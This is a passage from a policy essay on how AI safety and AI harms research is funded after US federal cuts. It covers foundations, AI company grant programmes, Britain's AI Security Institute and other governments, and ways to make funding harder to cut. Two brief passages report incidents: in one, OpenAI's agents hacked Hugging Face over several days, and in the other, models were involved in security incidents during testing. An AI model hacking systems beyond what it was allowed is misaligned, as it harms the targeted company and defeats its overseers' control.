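|---|---|---|---|
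| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Up to three months for open calls | Mostly organisations it approaches |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $20 million in 2026, by Manifund's estimate | Several months | Mostly academics; no AI safety call is open |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $63 million in its main 2026 round, most of it for AI | Five months | Mostly organisations |
| BlueDot Impact | About $9 million by November 2026, including some biosecurity | 5 to 12 days on average | Individuals and small projects |
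| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50 million over three to seven years | First response within 21 days | Individuals and young organisations in any country |

Only BlueDot is fast enough to provide bridge funding, the short-term money that keeps a team together after a grant ends. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000, but the average so far is about $3,000. The hypothetical team that lost its NSF grant after month 14 spent $16,700 a month, so even the maximum would last only five weeks. In 2025, the Spencer Foundation and three other foundations set up a bridge fund for education researchers whose NSF grants had ended. It offered up to $25,000 each, which would have lasted the same team about six weeks. Grants of this size can pay a student until the end of term or make a dataset usable, but they can't replace the $367,000 the team lost.

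### The fields that foundations leave out

NSF terminated about $1.4 billion of grants, and its new funding fell by $1.8 billion by September 2026. No foundation could cover all of that, but only a small part of it concerned AI. Misinformation researchers probably lost less than $30 million, an amount Coefficient commits in about eleven days. Donors therefore have enough money to rescue the whole field, but they mostly want to fund other work.

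Coefficient's AI work focuses on catastrophic risks. Its last call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for work to reduce such risks, according to *Request for Proposals*, a listing for applicants. A political scientist could have used the money to compare state laws on dangerous models, but an economist studying whether labels on AI-generated videos reduce fraud would have struggled to qualify.

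There is a decent argument for this. A donor who takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could kill a very large number of people should probably spend most of the money on that risk, and private donors have no duty to fill gaps the government leaves. But the technical researchers who benefit have lost the least, and they can still get federal money. AI Forge, a programme run by NSF and the defence research agency DARPA with help from the federal AI testing centre, offers US universities about $1.5 million per project for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

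The best funding prospect for research on AI harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar. In October 2025 they promised $500 million over five years for five subjects, which the MacArthur Foundation lists as democracy, education, culture, work and security. The security category covers automated decisions about credit and lending, so a study of biased hiring software would fit. AP described the coalition's aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over AI's future.

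On average that is $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone plans to commit in 2026, and it is also meant for artists, teachers and trade unions. The coalition's members spend part of it through their own programmes. In May 2026 the coalition's shared fund announced its first grants, totalling just over $18 million, but had not yet assigned $10 million of that. Nine organisations got $500,000 each, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). They include the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour and government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

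Several of the nine are advocacy groups or support journalism. They may well use research, but few could take over a university project with two doctoral students. The planned open call for the other $10 million would help academics more if its rules let them apply. Even then, it could pay for only about 16 grants of $600,000.

European funding for this kind of work is smaller still. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that the fund gave out €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals. Divided equally, the money would have come to about €7,400 per proposal.

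### Pressure on private funders

Foundations don't depend on federal grants, so an agency can't punish them by ending one. But Congress can tax them, prosecutors can investigate them, and opponents can attack their reputations or target the groups they support.

Critics accuse AI safety donors of buying influence over policy. That suspicion lay behind the House Science Committee's letter about RAND in 2023. The same year, Politico reported that money from Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists who worked as fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Even honest fellows could see AI much as their sponsor did.

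The charge has some merit, because some of these donors have strong opinions about regulation. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI. He is entitled to these views, and many donors who dislike regulation also pay for research. But if a donor who wants a liability law pays for a study of the subject, a legislator who reads the study should be able to find that out.

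Coefficient and its main donors' foundation sometimes invest in AI companies. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that both will by default give those shares to a malaria charity, so that they don't profit from the policies they support. This is a good answer to suspicions of a financial motive, but it doesn't address the simpler complaint that a few rich people's beliefs determine which studies get done.

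Private funders can also drop people for their opinions. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to public statements by the recipient. A federal agency that did this would risk a lawsuit for viewpoint discrimination, but someone who loses a private grant has to rely on whatever contract they have.

Some funders are wary of policy work for more mundane reasons. When the Long-Term Future Fund, a small AI safety funder, closed in August 2026, its managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and "policy-adjacent work". US tax law limits how much charities can lobby and largely forbids private foundations from paying for lobbying. Distinguishing between studying a bill and promoting it is no easier for a foundation's lawyers than it was for CDC after the Dickey Amendment.

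The federal government has begun to scrutinize foundations more closely. In September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum directing investigators to pursue the funders of political violence. The New York Times reported that a senior Justice Department official had asked prosecutors to draw up plans for investigating George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Neither step concerned AI research, but a foundation's board may become more selective about its grants before it learns how broadly officials read the memorandum. The House had also voted that spring to raise the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10%, but the Senate dropped the increase.

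Pressure can come from AI companies too. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its conversion to a more conventional company, including Encode and the Midas Project, and demanded information about their funding. OpenAI was defending itself at the time against a lawsuit by Elon Musk over the conversion. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, explained that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking Musk's money.

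Kwon's question was fair, because a competitor's secret funding of a campaign against OpenAI would be relevant to the lawsuit and the public would want to know about it. But Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the subpoena also demanded his group's private communications about California's AI safety bill, which is much harder to connect to Musk. A group with a handful of employees can't easily afford the lawyers to contest such a demand. Donors may also hesitate to support it if a company's lawyers will read their emails as a result.

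### Money from AI companies

The leading AI companies' joint grant programme is small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic partners and a little over $10 million, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association for safety work. Coefficient gave about the same amount to Tsimerman's institute.

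The fund is also slow. It called for proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners in December 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, eleven teams chosen from more than 100 applicants shared just over $5 million. Several teams were at North American universities, so researchers in the United States can get this money. Most projects were about biological weapons, hacking or the behaviour of AI agents. The rest of the fund will go to narrow technical projects.

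Individual companies and their affiliates offer more, though often with restrictions:

- Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, has promised $5 million for safety research in the United States and Britain. It pays the researcher's institution and accepts applications at any time.
- Nvidia has committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to research on the safety of AI agents, but only in Britain.
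- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million of grants in June 2026 for what it calls AI resilience. By November it had published neither a list of recipients nor a way to apply.

Feigenbaum and Weitzner think the technology industry may become a crucial source of money for research on computing and law. They hope companies will see the federal retreat as a threat to their supply of trained people and basic research. That is plausible for technical work, but a company has a less obvious reason to pay a legal scholar to work out what a rejected job applicant should be able to demand from employers that use its software.

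The main conflict of interest in company funding is that a company can influence research by choosing the question, without altering any results. It may fund a better method for detecting misuse, which it can use in its own products, but never fund a study of whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. Evidence from medicine suggests that sponsorship also affects conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Nobody has shown that AI research is different, though it may be.

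Companies and researchers have three common safeguards, one of which is to pool the money so that no single company controls a grant. Pooling protects a researcher whose findings would embarrass only Google, but it gives little protection to one whose findings would support expensive rules for all four companies, because they share an interest in avoiding such rules.

Another safeguard is to let outsiders choose the projects. The AI Safety Fund started this way. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, administered it independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the Forum, which is the companies' association, took over the fund after less than two years of independent administration. There is no sign that the companies arranged this, or that the Forum chose worse projects.

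The remaining safeguard is a guaranteed right to publish. In one encouraging case, a project supported by the AI Safety Fund published a result that was unflattering to OpenAI, one of the fund's sponsors. The fund helped SecureBio, a nonprofit, develop a test of whether AI models can help with dangerous laboratory work on viruses, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes. SecureBio and its partners reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test.

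This is weak evidence that the safeguards work in general. Companies want to know whether their models could help someone make a weapon, so SecureBio's result was useful to them even though it looked bad. A better test would be a company-funded study that recommended a costly law or found a product harmful in ordinary use. Knowing which proposals the funds turned down would also help, but they don't usually publish that.

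Access to models creates a subtler dependence than grants do. A researcher who tests a company's model usually needs an account, often needs free credits, and sometimes needs a version without the normal safeguards. The company can withdraw any of these. Independent funding only partly reduces this dependence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Coefficient is giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years, so Redwood can offend OpenAI without worrying about its next grant. But Redwood still needs a company's cooperation to investigate what happens inside that company.

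### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its US counterpart. The British science ministry planned to give it £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026, the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread evenly over the three years to 2029/30, that would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

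The institute has nevertheless moved in the same direction as the American one. Until February 2025 it was called the AI Safety Institute. The UK government then renamed it and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

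The timing of the renaming suggests American influence. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, notes that it came days after Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. But ministers also had their own reasons. They were relying on AI for economic growth, and they announced a partnership with Anthropic on the day of the renaming.

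Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, technical researchers lost nothing through the announcement. But people who study discrimination by AI had reason to look elsewhere for funding. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned".

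By October 2026, British politics had shifted again, towards more spending. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during testing, and governments and companies had just shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to fears about these events. The government also promised £23 million over three years to its AI Economics Institute, whose work on AI's effects on jobs and living standards is closer to AI policy research than anything the security institute does.

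American researchers can get some of the British money. The best route so far has been the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. US charities and any university eligible for NSF grants could apply, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford were among the winners.

The fund opened in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million as other governments, foundations and companies joined. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects. That is a success rate of about 7%, well below NSF's usual one in five. The average grant was around £450,000. Applicants waited about five months, from the deadline on 10 September to the announcement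 in February 2026.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also took part. The panel that assessed the full proposals was independent of the staff who helped applicants, but the guidance let each funder score applications by its own criteria. The guidance doesn't explain how much weight a company's score carried, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI could withhold its money from a project it disliked.

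The programme has also proved less permanent than it first looked. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The institute has already run a smaller Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and was open to universities and nonprofits abroad, according to its *AISI Challenge Fund*.

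### Canada, the European Union and US states

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, backed Britain's Alignment Project, through which Americans could compete for some Canadian money. Canada's own grants are mainly for researchers in Canada. Political interest in AI safety there has declined somewhat. In 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and should pay more attention to the economic benefits.

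The European Union's main research programme, Horizon Europe, rarely pays American universities, although they can join a project at their own expense. Its most generous grants for individual scientists, from the European Research Council, are open to any nationality, but recipients have to work in Europe for much of the time. In May 2025 the EU announced €500 million over three years to attract researchers from abroad. These programmes are most useful to postdocs who are free to move, and don't really replace lost funding for a professor with a house, a lab and students in the United States.

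Europe's politics have also shifted, though this has affected the rules more than the research. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the EU's AI Act. That could make research on the act more useful, since legislators rewriting a law may want evidence about it, but less welcome to officials who have already decided to simplify it.

Feigenbaum and Weitzner hope that US states will create their own research programmes. Some states have started by providing or planning computing power for researchers. New York's Empire AI, which has more than $400 million from the state, universities and donors, gives researchers at its member universities access to advanced computing. California's 2025 law on AI safety set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which still depends on the legislature for money. These projects help people who need to run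 large models, but they don't pay for work such as a psychologist's interviews with users. Researchers in other states usually can't apply, and a state with a budget deficit can cut research faster than Congress can, because most states have to balance their budgets.

### Making funding harder to cut

A team that wants to survive the next change of government can rely on several funders, get its money in advance, build an endowment or arrange legal help, though each option has drawbacks.

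A team with several funders loses less when one of them stops paying. If the team with the $600,000 grant had raised $200,000 from each of three sources and one had stopped paying after month 14, it would have lost about $122,000 instead of $367,000, and could probably have kept the postdoc or both students. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, has several funders on a larger scale. It secured more than $30 million in 2025 from backers including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

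Raising money from several funders takes more time than raising it from one. If one application in five succeeds, a researcher needs 15 applications on average to win three grants, compared with five to win one. Each funder then wants its own reports and may have its own view of what the team should publish.

Funders that appear separate may also depend on the same person's money. Coefficient accounts for more than half of what the funders in Manifund's guide expect to give in 2026. Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and helping to finance Lightcone Commons, a newer joint fund. Coefficient has given BlueDot $25.6 million. A team with grants from all four could lose most of its money if Moskovitz changed his mind or lost his fortune. Coefficient is at least broadening its donor base, having directed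 over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than double the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

A foundation can pay the whole $600,000 of a three-year grant on the first day. Nobody can then withhold the second year's instalment because of an election or an awkward finding. But the funder needs all three years' money at once and loses its easiest way of stopping a project that is going badly, and many funders won't accept that. The Alignment Project instead pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported its progress. A team that spends $16,700 a month would have to cover at least the first month's wages itself. A university can do this easily, but a new nonprofit may not be able to.

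An endowment is money that an institution invests so that it can spend the returns indefinitely. If it spends 4% a year, it needs $5 million to give our team its $200,000 a year. The same $5 million would pay for eight three-year grants of that size, so a donor has to value permanence highly to prefer the endowment. A donor who expects AI to transform the world within five years has little reason to fund one, which probably explains why so little of the new AI safety money goes to endowments.

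University endowments are also exposed to political pressure. In 2025, Congress raised the tax on the richest universities' investment income from 1.4% to as much as 8%. They still keep more than 90% of that income, and the tax is a much milder threat than having a grant terminated.

**Legal support.** The Knight Foundation and Columbia University set up the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2016 with $60 million, including a $50 million endowment. At 4%, the endowment yields about $2 million a year, which no agency can terminate and which doesn't need an AI company's approval. The institute represents the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a membership group for people who study technology companies, in the lawsuit over visas.

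Groups like these usually charge their clients nothing, but a lawsuit still takes up a researcher's time and may require her to hand over years of emails. They also have few lawyers and prefer cases that could set a precedent, so they may turn down a professor who lost a $268,000 grant for no clear reason, even if she has a good claim. Her chances improve if she joins with other researchers, as the University of California plaintiffs did, and if she asks for help before she replies to a subpoena or deletes anything.
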